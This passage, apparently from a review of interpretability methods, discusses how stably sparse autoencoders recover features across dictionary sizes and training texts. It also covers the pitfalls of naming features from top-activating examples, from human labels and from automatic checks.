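The guarantee is weak. If the frequencies fall off as $1/i^2$, the sum on the right is roughly proportional to $1/m$, so the condition covers only about the first $\sqrt{m/C}$ atoms. For 131,072 features and $C = 1$, that is about 360 atoms. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found much better recovery in simulations and think stronger theorems are possible.

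They tested three predictions on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search:

- Features in small dictionaries should persist in larger ones. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should overlap. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.
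- General concepts that disappear as a dictionary grows should return later. In a dictionary of 512 features, the feature for words beginning with "a" was active for 96% of the words beginning with "ab". With 2,048 features the figure fell to 24%, and with 131,072 it rose again to 95%.

The third result suggests that absorption depends partly on dictionary size. It also depends on how many features may be active at once, since the temporary loss disappeared when Peng, Kleinberg and Garg allowed more active features in the smaller dictionaries. They recommend larger dictionaries with a suitable limit on active features.

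This is the best evidence so far that SAEs find something stable, but between 41% and 74% of directions had no match when the training texts changed. The choice of texts therefore still shapes the list of concepts, much as the probe dataset does for older methods. The theory's guarantees do not cover rare atoms, or two atoms that always occur together, which no dictionary learned from the data alone can separate. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg have not yet tested the theory on the internal activations of models that write text. Even a perfectly recovered atom is only a property that one can read from the representation, and the theory does not cover whether later calculations use it.

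### Naming what the method finds

A feature is a direction and a list of scores. To use it in an explanation, someone has to say what it means, and a dictionary of 131,072 features has far too many for people to name. So researchers usually show a language model some texts in which the feature is strongly active and others in which it isn't, and ask what the first group has in common. To check the resulting description, they give a language model only that description and have it predict which new texts activate the feature.

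People don't always agree on what to call an extracted concept. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people groups of segments from ACE and asked for one word for each group. On average, 56% gave the most common answer or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". If the network responds only to faces, the name "person" would lead a user to wrongly expect it to respond to someone seen from behind.

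Names based on the strongest examples can sound convincing even when there is no concept to name. In an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), which Shi and colleagues recount, people looked at the sentences that scored highest on single activations of BERT and found a common pattern in 80% of the sets. They also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in the same space, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly picked sentences. One activation received three confident but incompatible descriptions when its top sentences came from three different collections of text.

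The automatic check doesn't fully solve this. In an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs with frozen or nearly frozen random directions scored 0.87 on the check, and ordinary SAEs scored 0.90. A high score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but the model may not use the feature, or a second training run may not find it.

Strong examples also don't show how a feature behaves on other inputs. One feature in a dictionary by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg was active for texts about mathematical transforms, for electrical transformers, and for a question about Autobots, the robots in the *Transformers* films. The largest dictionary had separate features for these. Anyone who saw only the mathematical examples would have named the feature too narrowly. The name "begins with S" is too broad for the S feature, but no number of strong examples would show that the feature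 is inactive for "short".

Some concepts may not fit into a single feature. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles, which need two dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) report that SAEs cover such shapes with many features, each active for a small part. In most of the dictionaries they tested, some features represented a year's decade and others its final digit. The label "1990s" would be correct for one of the decade features, but a list of such labels doesn't describe how the model represents time.

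Finally, whoever names a feature can only use the words they have. Lang and colleagues' experts could not always describe a change they saw, and a language model trained on human writing has mostly human words to draw on. A feature that no word fits will get the nearest available one or be labelled "uninterpretable". Either way, naming the features brings back the gap in the concept library.

The gap is smaller than before because the feature is now in the dictionary. A user can ablate it and measure its effect. They can also teach it through examples without naming it, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's chess concepts.
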